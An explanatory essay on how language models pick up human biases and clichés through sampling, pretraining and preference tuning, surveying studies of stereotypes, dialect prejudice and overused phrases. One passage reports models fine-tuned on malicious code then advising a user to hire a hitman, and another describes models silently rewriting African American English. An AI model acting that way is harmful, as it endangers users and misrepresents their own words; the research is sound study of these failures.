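# Human bias and cliché in language models, and how far users can control what the models write

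## How a language model comes to write as it does

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it first on an enormous body of text, much of it by human writers, and then on examples and ratings of good answers. The models write fluently, but they repeat human stereotypes and common errors of judgement, which researchers call bias. They also use certain phrases, names and figures of speech far more often than human writers do, and researchers often call these clichés "slop". Both of these persistent habits start with the way models learn, and how far they can be changed depends partly on which controls developers and users each have.

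### Prediction and sampling

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In a simplified example, the text so far is "The old house stood at the end of the" and only three tokens can follow: "road" with a probability of 60%, "street" with 30% and "orchard" with 10%. The program draws one of them at random in these proportions, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next token. It repeats these steps to produce a whole essay. Because the draws are random, two people who type the same request can get different essays.

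Temperature is a setting that governs how much chance enters the draw. The model first gives each candidate a raw score u, and *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) sets out the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities at temperature t:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities in the example stay at 60% for "road", 30% for "street" and 10% for "orchard". At 0.5, the formula in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so "road" rises to 78%, while "street" drops to 20% and "orchard" to 2%. At 2, it takes square roots instead, which gives roughly 47%, 33% and 19%. Close to 0, the model picks "road" almost every time. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates.

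*Decoding Decoded* (2024) describes two related settings that exclude unlikely words altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. With p at 0.8, the program would keep "road" and "street" and never write "orchard".

Someone reading one answer would not notice any of this. But one model may serve millions of people, and its mild tendency to write "road" then shows up across all their documents.

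### What each stage of training adds

Sampling reshapes probabilities that training has already set. Training has several stages, and at each one the model learns from people's text or judgements.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability it gives to the token that really came next. If "road" follows a given sequence of words 60 times out of 100, the sum is highest when the model gives "road" a probability of 60%. A perfectly trained model, sampled at a temperature of 1, would therefore use a phrase about as often as its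 training text does. Pretraining on human text easily explains how a model picks up the stereotypes in its sources, but alone it does not so easily explain why a model should use a phrase many times more often than people do.

Few developers disclose their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the data and code for every stage of a family of models. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76% of the pretraining text. Academic documents make up 14%, computer code 7%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. The developers also chose which web pages to keep. Their first filters removed about 85% of 252.6 billion web documents, and removing duplicates cut the remainder to 9.7 billion. They then trained a classifier to grade pages by quality, using examples of good text that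 included people's conversations with chatbots. In their illustration of the next step, they drop the worst 40% of pages and include the best 5% seven times. Text that resembles a chatbot's answers may therefore get more weight in pretraining, before the model is trained as a chatbot.

People no longer write all of the text used in pretraining. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, trained a family of six open models with about 10 trillion tokens of machine-written text; four of the six share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens in total. The team notes that synthetic text on this scale "easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns", and it varies the prompts that generate the text to prevent this. A model trained today therefore picks up human habits partly through the output of earlier models.

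Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model given one quiz question may well produce another, because quiz questions usually come in lists. Everything developers then do to turn the base model into an assistant is called post-training.

Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning on example answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with good responses, and only its predictions of the response count. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, and the fine-tuning set held some 13,000 prompts from customers and the contractors. The reasoning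 version of Olmo 3 learned from more than two million examples. Other models wrote most of the answers, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two Chinese reasoning models. Ettinger and colleagues filtered these answers for excessive repetition, among other faults, but the new model is trained to reproduce the turns of phrase in the remaining answers as much as the reasoning.

Pretraining and fine-tuning are also becoming less distinct. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a method that builds instruction following into the pretraining text, all of which is synthetic. Ettinger and colleagues keep the stages separate but add example instructions and answers late in the training of their base model.

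Preference tuning comes next in the usual order. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It assigns each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and its training minimises

−log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

where σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. A lead of one point means that a contractor would pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. The researchers then trained the assistant to earn high scores, minus a penalty that grows as its probabilities move away from those of the fine-tuned model. This whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

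In the exact solution to the trade-off between score and penalty, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score for the answer and β is the strength of the penalty. If the three endings from the earlier example are treated as whole answers, β is 1, and the reward model gives "orchard" two points more than the others, the probability of "orchard" rises from 10% to 45% and that of "road" falls to 37%. Preference tuning can thus make "orchard" the most likely ending, which no change in temperature could do. This is why a modest but consistent taste among raters can change a model's prose so much.

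*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The solution ties an answer's reward to the ratio between its new and old probabilities, so that ratio can serve as the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) therefore trains the model on pairs of answers, raising the ratio for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflects "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mainly their contractors and researchers, and not any broader notion of human values. Raters also tend to prefer familiar text, and this typicality bias may explain part of the models' clichés. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a general move from human raters to language models as judges, largely to save money and reduce variability. The reasoning version of Olmo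 3 used no judge at this stage. Its developers took the preferred answer from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, assuming the larger model's answer would be better.

Developers then often apply reinforcement learning more widely, using rewards that need not come from a model of human taste. The model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from checking the answer or running the code, but conversational answers cannot be checked this way. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts at this stage were conversational, and Qwen3 32B scored each answer to them between 0 and 1. Qwen3 32B had also written the preferred answers for DPO, so its habits could enter Olmo 3 at both stages.

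Each score applies to a whole answer. GRPO, the method that Ettinger and colleagues adapted, samples several answers to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, and training raises the probability of every token in the answer that scored 0.9, including any stock phrase that did not affect the score.

The order of the stages also varies. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in five areas, such as search and scientific reasoning, merged them into one model, and then did another round of fine-tuning on examples. The makers of the leading commercial models publish much less, so it is hard to know how closely they follow either recipe.

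### Who holds which controls

Developers train the model and write the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Users of a chat assistant control the prompt, meaning whatever they type. Many assistants also let users write custom instructions, which the product adds to every conversation, and choose a preset personality from a menu of tones. People who download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, have much more control.

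| Control | Developer | User of a chat assistant | User of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and reward signals | Chooses them | None | Only for further training |
| Weights | Sets them | None | Can change them |
| System prompt | Writes it | None | Can write it |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Sets them | Usually none | Can set them |
| Custom instructions and preset personalities | Designs the feature | Writes or selects them | Can write equivalents |
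| Prompt | None | Writes it | Writes it |

Almost everything in the middle column is text. A user's instruction becomes part of the text so far and changes the probabilities of what follows, but it doesn't change the model's weights. A model's steerability is how close such instructions can bring its output to what the user wants.

Businesses and programmers who pay for direct access to a commercial model have more control than ordinary users but less than the developer. They can write their own system prompts, and they used to be able to set the temperature routinely, though this is now less common. Anthropic removed the temperature, top-p and top-k settings with Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to such models, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a request changes the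 temperature or top-p from its default. It also advises programmers to leave the temperature unset for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI rejects the setting. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, fixes the temperature of its kimi-k2.6 model on its own service. Someone who finds these models' prose too predictable therefore cannot raise the temperature to make less likely words more common, and has to ask for variety in the prompt instead.

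Open weights remove that restriction, but using them takes equipment and skill. The smallest K2-Horizon model takes up 2.2 gigabytes and can run on a phone. The largest takes up 758 gigabytes and needs a server with several specialised processors, so most people cannot have the fullest control over the strongest open models.

### The argument in four claims

A common worry about language models runs these facts together into one argument. It contains four separate claims:

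1. Absorption: models take up biases and clichés from the text and the judgements that go into their training.
2. Unreliable direction: developers cannot yet dependably get the output they intend, even with all the controls they hold.
3. Limited control: users who steer by instruction can change the output only in part, or only with side effects, meaning changes they did not ask for.
4. Influence: what the models write alters the wording and the views of the people who use them.

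Any one of these claims can be true while another is false. Absorption might be universal and still do little harm if developers could reliably train away its effects. Unreliable direction can limit users' control, as is often claimed, because a user's instruction works only as well as the training that taught the model to follow instructions, but either problem can occur without the other. A developer might fail to rid a model of a stock phrase across millions of conversations, while one user removes it from a single letter by asking. A developer with perfect command of a model might also choose to give it a fixed voice that no user could alter. A model without bias that obeyed every instruction could still influence how people write, and a badly biased one would change nobody's views if its readers ignored it.

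## Biases learned from human text

Researchers use "bias" to mean at least four different things, and the evidence that language models learn it from human text is much better for some of them than for others.

### Four kinds of bias

A stereotyped association links a group of people to a trait or role. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and then asked it who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 was more likely to assign the wedding workshop to Julia and the management workshop to Ben.

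Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgement. In the framing effect, for instance, changing the wording but not the facts alters a decision. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives the example of a model that prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". This preference is a mistake because the two descriptions are logically equivalent.

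A content preference is a tendency to pass on some kinds of information more than others. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) asked ChatGPT to summarise a story about a girl's flight to Australia. ChatGPT kept more of the unpleasant events, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, than of the pleasant ones, such as a move to business class. The researchers point out that such a preference is neither good nor bad in itself. For example, a summary should probably include a warning that a shoe can sprain an ankle.

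Political lean is a consistent tilt towards one side's positions. A model would show it if, over many questions about rent control, it regularly gave the supporters' case more room and firmer wording than the opponents'. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, is different because the direction of the tilt depends on the user. Political lean is the hardest of the four to score because people disagree about what counts as neutral.

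### Resnik's argument from design

Philip Resnik, a linguist at the University of Maryland, thinks that harmful bias follows from what a language model is. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, begins with a definition that carries no blame. Bias is the degree to which a system's outputs follow from its prior disposition and not from the case in front of it:

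B = 1 / D( P(o | a) ‖ P(o) )

P(o | a) is the probability of output o given input a, P(o) is the probability of o regardless of the input, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If a recruiter gives every applicant the same answer, the two distributions are identical, so D is 0 and the bias is infinite.

Bias becomes harmful when a decision draws on information that should not count, such as an applicant's race. Resnik therefore compares a system's outputs with and without that information. The printed formula again takes the inverse of the difference. This appears to be a slip, because a recruiter whose decisions never changed when someone deleted the applicants' names would have infinite harmful bias. The difference itself fits the definition Resnik gives in words.

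The argument runs through four premises:

1. Developers pretrain a language model to match the probabilities of human text, and the closeness of the match is what makes it a good model.
2. A model that matches human text very well also captures much of the hidden structure that produced the text, and this includes people's prejudices as well as their grammar.
3. Word statistics do not mark which parts of that structure are acceptable to use.
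4. Post-training cannot reliably remove the unacceptable parts.

Resnik supports the premise about word statistics with three facts about nurses in the United States: they work in healthcare, they tend to wear blue on the job, and most of them would wear a dress to a formal event. Only the first is part of what the word "nurse" means; the other two are just common. Nobody minds if a person or a program uses blue clothing as a clue that someone is a nurse. The dress is common because most nurses are women, and a party guest who used it to guess which other guest was a nurse would give offence. A language model learns all three facts in the same way, from which words appear near each other. "Nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of its meaning and near "she" because of how society distributes jobs, but a model can't distinguish these two cases from the word counts.

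Resnik argues that post-training with RLHF replaces the poorly understood biases of millions of writers with those of a few raters. Resnik also argues that norms can change faster than companies release models, that the penalty that keeps a tuned model close to the original preserves its biases along with its knowledge, and that developers cannot see what the tuning has done inside the model. Resnik cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write malicious code. The models then gave harmful advice on unrelated matters, such as suggesting that a user who was fed up with a husband consider hiring a hitman.

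The premise about pretraining accurately describes the training objective. But Resnik acknowledges that the argument assumes a huge, largely unselected sample of human writing, and developers have moved some way from that. The Olmo 3 team discarded most of its web pages, and almost half of the main K2-Horizon corpus is machine-written. Developers could select and generate text to build a less prejudiced corpus, but the models that write synthetic text also learned from people, and filters can introduce their own biases.

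### What models take from their sources

Since the first months of ChatGPT, experiments have supported the idea that models pick up the habits of the people who wrote their training text. Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested the version of 9 January 2023 with the transmission chain, a psychology method in which each participant retells a story to the next, as in the game of telephone. They asked ChatGPT to shorten a story, then to shorten its own summary, and then to shorten that second summary. They ran five chains for each experiment and measured how much of each kind of information survived. The material came from five earlier experiments with people, so they could check whether ChatGPT favoured the same content.

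It did in all five. The gaps below are the estimated differences in the share of information that ChatGPT retained.

| Content that survived better | Compared with | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with gender stereotypes | Inconsistent with them | 6 |
| Negative | Positive | 12 |
| Social, such as an affair with a professor | Non-social, such as the weather | 32 |
| Threat-related | Other negative and neutral statements | 52 |
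| Negative, social or biologically strange | Other content in two invented creation myths | 8 |

ChatGPT also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively. When a man in the story took an old woman's bag, the summaries mostly described him as stealing it rather than helping her. Most of the change happened in the first summary, so an ordinary user who asks for only one would get nearly the full effect.

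ChatGPT favoured details that fit gender stereotypes from the start of the chain, whereas participants in the original study at first kept more of the details that broke the stereotype and favoured the conventional ones only later. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute this difference to training text in which conventional details are more common, but they did not examine that text. They tested a model that is now almost four years old, using one prompt and, in most of the experiments, one story. They expected later models to keep preferences that nobody regards as harmful, because developers would have little reason to remove them.

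A stronger test compares what a model produces with both its sources and the world. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) uses age for this test because census records supply the true figures. The US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, yet in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles. The paper also examines nine language models trained on internet text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social categories more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories.

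They found the same bias in finished documents. In June 2024 they had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, half under women's names and half under men's, with the names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The women were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. When GPT-4o mini scored the résumés out of 100, older applicants did better, and age helped men more than women, though only by about one extra point for every 25 years. Young women scored higher than young men. A person reading one résumé would see nothing wrong with it, but an employer who used the model to screen thousands of applications would apply the same small bias to all of them.

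This result is evidence against a common defence of biased models, that they only reflect how things are. Unlike Resnik's statement about nurses and dresses, the association between women and youth in the workplace is false. The models learned it anyway because they are trained to fit text rather than census data.

Not every bias comes from human text, however. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models making real decisions can form social biases they did not have before. For example, a model that assigns jobs might by chance have early success with members of one group, keep choosing them, and so never collect evidence about the others. This could happen even if its training text were free of bias.

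### Can post-training supply the missing norms?

One objection to Resnik is that models need not learn which associations are unfair from pretraining alone. Word counts may not identify them, but people write a great deal about unfairness, and raters can mark unfair answers down. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the difference between acceptable and unacceptable inferences, and concedes that the paper does not prove that models fail to encode it.

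The objection is also consistent with the mathematics of preference tuning. Suppose a pretrained model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 90% of the time and with "he" 10%. With the penalty strength β at 1, a reward 2.2 points higher for "he" makes the two equally likely. The penalty discourages such a change but does not prevent it. In principle, raters can undo any association that they notice and consistently mark down, though noticing it is difficult in practice.

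Bai and colleagues' findings fit this picture closely. They first gave GPT-4 several standard tests of open prejudice. On questions with too little information to single anyone out, such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. Earlier research had found that GPT-4 largely refused to agree with stereotyped statements. Pretrained models without such tuning had often produced openly prejudiced text, so bias on direct questions has fallen a great deal.

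The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with social groups. A model has no comparable reaction time, so they gave it a shuffled list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels beside each. With "Julia" and "Ben" as the labels and a list of wedding and office words, the score is

(share of wedding words given to Julia) + (share of office words given to Ben) − 1

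A score of 1 means that the model assigned every word to the stereotyped name, 0 means no overall bias in either direction, and −1 means a complete reversal of the stereotype. If a model assigns three of seven wedding words to Julia and six of seven office words to Ben, the score is 0.29. Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-weight Llama family, Bai and colleagues found significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one run, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". The larger models tended to show more of this bias, so it may not disappear as models improve.

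A second test asked for decisions, like the one about Julia and Ben's workshops, and again the models disadvantaged the marginalised group on 19 of 21 stereotypes. GPT-4 was much fairer when the researchers asked it about one person at a time rather than to compare two, and it endorsed female students studying science in 91% of cases. Bai and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may be partly responsible, since it trains models on comparisons between two answers, but they did not test this.

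Reasoning, the step-by-step working that many newer models write before answering, has since reduced the hidden associations in some models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave the word test to four model families, running it 50 times for each of fifteen stereotypes.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
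|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the clearest, because Apsel and Jones turned reasoning on and off in one model, whereas for OpenAI they had to compare two models. In both cases the score was more than two thirds lower with reasoning. Gemini and Llama hardly changed, so reasoning alone does not explain the improvement. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also mention other studies in which reasoning made open bias worse.

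Apsel and Jones's second experiment bears directly on Resnik's premise about word statistics. Some words are neutral in meaning but usually appear near positive or negative words. For example, "cause" tends to appear near "damage" and "illness", and "restore" near "peace" and "health". They tested whether reasoning also weakened these harmless associations, and it did not. If the models could not distinguish unacceptable associations from harmless ones, reasoning should have affected both or neither. At least some finished models therefore treat stereotypes differently from other associations, whether they learned to do so from people's writing or from post-training.

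Resnik replies that good behaviour on a test does not prove that the underlying bias has gone. This is a fair caution, but it also means that hardly any behavioural result could count against the argument. Resnik indeed holds that testing alone should not settle the question and that researchers need to understand the mechanism. A weaker conclusion seems better supported, namely that training on prediction does not guarantee that a model will be free of harmful bias, and that later repairs mostly correct the biases that somebody thought to look for.

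### Dialect prejudice

Bias based on dialect is one that the repairs missed. African American English is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, and a writer who uses it reveals something about their background without stating it. As *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts, Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that language models produced fairly positive stereotypes of African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but harsh judgments of people when only their dialect hinted at it, a pattern the researchers called covert racism.

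Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. The models annotated texts, which resembles the labelling work that researchers and companies give them. The table shows how ratings changed when a text was in African American English rather than Standard American English.

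| Rating | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a statistically significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 | 19 |
| Education | −0.688 | 19 | 19 |
| Hireability | −0.305 | 19 | 14 |
| Intelligence | −0.179 | 16 | 11 |
| Self-discipline | −0.148 | 16 | 9 |
| Anger | +0.153 | 19 | 9 |

The largest gap, in ratings of professionalism, is also the easiest to dispute, because many employers do treat Standard English as the professional register. A model that rates another dialect as less professional may be describing that convention, however unfair it is. This explanation is weaker for education and hardly applies to intelligence or self-discipline. The gaps for those two traits are smaller and less consistent, but grammar is not evidence of either. Discrimination was much less uniform when race was indicated by a name rather than a dialect,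 which suggests that developers have dealt with names more successfully.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models judged tweets in African American English less favourably even when they saw one tweet at a time, and that the gap grew when they saw both dialects together. Naming the dialect increased the bias in every model and for every trait. Hofmann and colleagues found what looks like the opposite effect when they mentioned race rather than dialect. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race but not about dialect.

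The problem extends beyond race and English. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) used association and decision tasks to test models on seven regional varieties from Germany, where more than 40% of people speak a regional dialect. Every model they tested, including GPT-5 and Llama models, rated dialect speakers less favourably than speakers of Standard German, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025).

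Besides judging speakers of a dialect, a model can erase the dialect from their writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes models that turn African American English into Standard English without saying so. Black users in earlier research found these corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses the dialect. Some remedies for the unfair judgement also erase the dialect, because they first translate the text into Standard English.

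### Where biases enter

Research on dialect suggests that bias enters language models at more than one stage of training. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites estimates that African American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training sets, partly because quality filters discard it more often than other text. Trying to keep only well-written pages can therefore strengthen a bias already present in the raw web. Reward models also tend to score Standard English higher, and their accuracy is about 4% lower on average for texts in African American English, so preference tuning strengthens the bias further.

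Researchers disagreed about the origin of cognitive biases in language models. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) compared pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions and found little or no bias in the pretrained models but pronounced bias in the fine-tuned ones, in most categories. This suggested that fine-tuning caused the biases. Itzhak and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that earlier paper, thought pretraining might instead leave a model with dispositions that stay hidden until fine-tuning teaches it to answer questions.

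They separated the two explanations by swapping the training data. They took two open pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of example answers that had originally turned each into an assistant, Tulu-2 and Flan. They then fine-tuned each model on each set, which gave four combinations:

| | Fine-tuned on Tulu-2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| **OLMo-7B** | Original pairing | Swapped |
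| **T5-11B** | Swapped | Original pairing |

The two models in a column should resemble each other if biases come from the fine-tuning examples, and the two in a row should if biases come from pretraining. The order of the examples and the starting values of some weights are random and also affect fine-tuning, so the researchers trained every combination three times with different random seeds.

They measured 32 cognitive biases in each resulting model by comparing its answers to pairs of prompts. For anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate, one prompt asked what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose. The other asked the same question after first asking whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. They converted the difference between the answers into a score from −1 to 1, and the 32 scores formed a profile of the model.

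The models' profiles grouped by pretraining. Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer to one another, on average, than to models with different pretraining, compared with about 4% for models that shared only their fine-tuning examples. On most measures of quality, grouping by pretraining matched or beat the groups that a clustering program found without any labels. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

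The individual scores help to reconcile this with the earlier finding. Belief bias leads people to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. On one measure of this bias, the pretrained OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero, at 0.04 and −0.03. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Fine-tuning had made the bias visible, but when the researchers swapped the fine-tuning examples, the direction of the bias in most of the models still depended on which pretrained model they came from. A developer who tests only the pretrained model may therefore miss the bias, and changing only the fine-tuning examples may do little to alter it.

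This supports Resnik's view that the biases arise early in training, though less decisively than the paper's title suggests. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, so the effect attributed to pretraining could come from either, and the experiment cannot show that human writing is the source. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have understated the effect of full fine-tuning. Their main experiment also left out preference tuning, the stage at which reward models could introduce other preferences.

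### Artificial tests and realistic use

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks that few users would set, such as writing "Julia" or "Ben" beside a list of nouns. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked whether results on such "trick tests" predict how a model behaves in ordinary use.

The researchers studied how seven models associate gender with occupation. In one of the artificial tests, they gave a model the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asked whom "he" referred to. They then changed "he" to "she" and checked whether the model still favoured the physician. In another, they measured how likely a model was to continue a phrase such as "accountant is" with a male or a female word. To test realistic use, they had the models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to enter an occupation,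 short descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for people learning English.

Results on the artificial tests did not match results on the realistic tasks. Picking the least biased model on the artificial tests would have identified the least biased model for realistic writing no more often than picking at random. Results on the realistic tasks did not agree well with one another either, so a model that wrote fair bedtime stories might still produce skewed user descriptions. The study compared only seven models and covered one sort of bias, but it is still a good reason to distrust any ranking of models by a single bias score.

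This is a weaker objection to the claim that bias exists, because Lum and colleagues found only that the artificial tests could not show which model was least biased in realistic writing, not that such writing was free of bias. Bai and colleagues did find that each one-point rise in GPT-4's score on their association test was linked to about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision on their other test. But they put both tasks in the same prompt and wrote the decisions to mirror the word lists, and they acknowledge that this may limit how far the result applies to ordinary use. The résumé study by Guilbeault and colleagues and the annotation study used tasks closer to real work, and both found bias.

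Artificial tests can also understate bias. Most dialect benchmarks use rules or a language model to convert Standard English into African American English, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* notes that real speakers face more bias than these imitations reveal.

Direct evidence of harm is even scarcer. When a reader of an early draft asked for it, Resnik searched the literature and consulted experts, but found it surprisingly hard to locate any systematic study of real-world harm from biased models. Resnik responds that regulators often delay or stop a new drug because of signs of danger in early tests, without waiting for proof of such harm.

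## Cliché and sameness, and how each is measured

Researchers who study the wording of models' answers measure over-representation and homogeneity. An expression's over-representation is the rate at which a model uses it divided by its rate in human text of the same kind. Clichés have high over-representation. Homogeneity is low variety among answers to the same request, whether they come from one model or several.

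A model can have either problem without the other. Suppose a model writes 100 wedding stories with 100 different plots, but in 40 of the stories a character's voice is "barely above a whisper". If human writers use that phrase in one wedding story out of 100, its over-representation is 40. If a model is asked to complete the simile "as busy as a" and writes "bee" every time, its answers are completely homogeneous, but most people would write "bee" too, so the over-representation is close to 1.

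"As busy as a bee" is a cliché in the everyday sense, a phrase that people have overused. Models use some of these phrases even more than people do. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports "one of the most" 2,787 times in a large collection of model text and 870 times in a human one, a ratio of 3.2 if the two are equally long. Other expressions are clichés only in model text. Few human writers have ever named a heroine Elara, but some language models do so very often. A dictionary of clichés would list "as busy as a bee" but not "Elara", so researchers have to find clichés of the second kind by counting how often they appear. The two kinds probably have different causes as well, because human text contains many examples of "one of the most" for a model to copy and very few of "Elara".

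### Words and phrases

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, compared the favourite words and phrases of 67 models. For each pattern p, they calculate

ρ(p) = f_model(p) / f_human(p)

where f is how often the pattern occurs in each body of text. A value of 1 means that the model uses the pattern as often as people do.

They had the models answer creative-writing prompts, many of them from Reddit, and listed the 120 words and 40 three-word phrases with the highest ratios for each model. They counted a pattern only if it appeared in answers to at least three prompts, which kept a character's name from a single story off the list. They also dropped very common words, so "voice barely whisper" in their results stands for "voice barely above a whisper". The table shows the share of models that had each pattern on their list.

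| Word | Share of models | Three-word phrase | Share of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| flickered | 98.5% | voice barely whisper | 68.7% |
| flicker | 94.0% | said voice low | 61.2% |
| flickering | 92.5% | air thick scent | 49.3% |
| leaned | 82.1% | took deep breath | 44.8% |
| muttered | 82.1% | smile playing lips | 43.3% |

"Flickered" was on the lists of overused patterns for 66 of the 67 models, and "voice barely whisper" was on the lists for 46. These figures show how many models overuse a pattern, but a reader of any one story might still never see it. In some models, though, the repetition is hard to miss. Mistral Small 3.1, an open model from a French company, produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in its answers to 96 prompts.

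In 2,000 stories by Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, the name Elara was 85,513 times as common as in human text, and "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as common. These ratios depend heavily on how rarely people use the pattern. If human writers used a name once in a billion words, a model would reach Elara's ratio by using it once in about 12,000 words. Readers would be bothered more by a phrase that people use on every page and a model uses five times as often.

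How overused a word appears also depends on the human text used for comparison. Paech and colleagues took their human rates for single words from wordfreq, a library of word frequencies in general English, and their rates for phrases from Reddit stories and the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg. "Muttered" and "leaned" are much more common in human fiction than in news reports or encyclopaedias, so part of their excess probably comes from comparing stories with general English. The comparison for phrases is fairer, though many Gutenberg books are a century old. The prompts may also affect the results. "Containment" and "addendum" were on about three quarters of the word lists, perhaps because several prompts called for stories in the form of official files.

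Paech and colleagues note that lists from creative writing do not apply to other kinds of text, such as professional writing. They also found that lists are similar for models within a family but differ between families, so no single list of banned words would suit every model.

### Grammar

Word counts miss habits of grammar and rhetoric, which can appear in any vocabulary. To study these habits, Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and versions of Meta's Llama 3, 500 words of a human-written text and asked for the next 500. They compared the result with the human author's own next passage, which had the same genre, subject and opening. This is a much closer match than comparing stories with general English. They counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber.

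*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises the main figures. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, used present participial clauses ("She closed the door, *leaving the letter on the table*") two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "completion" from "complete", 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did.

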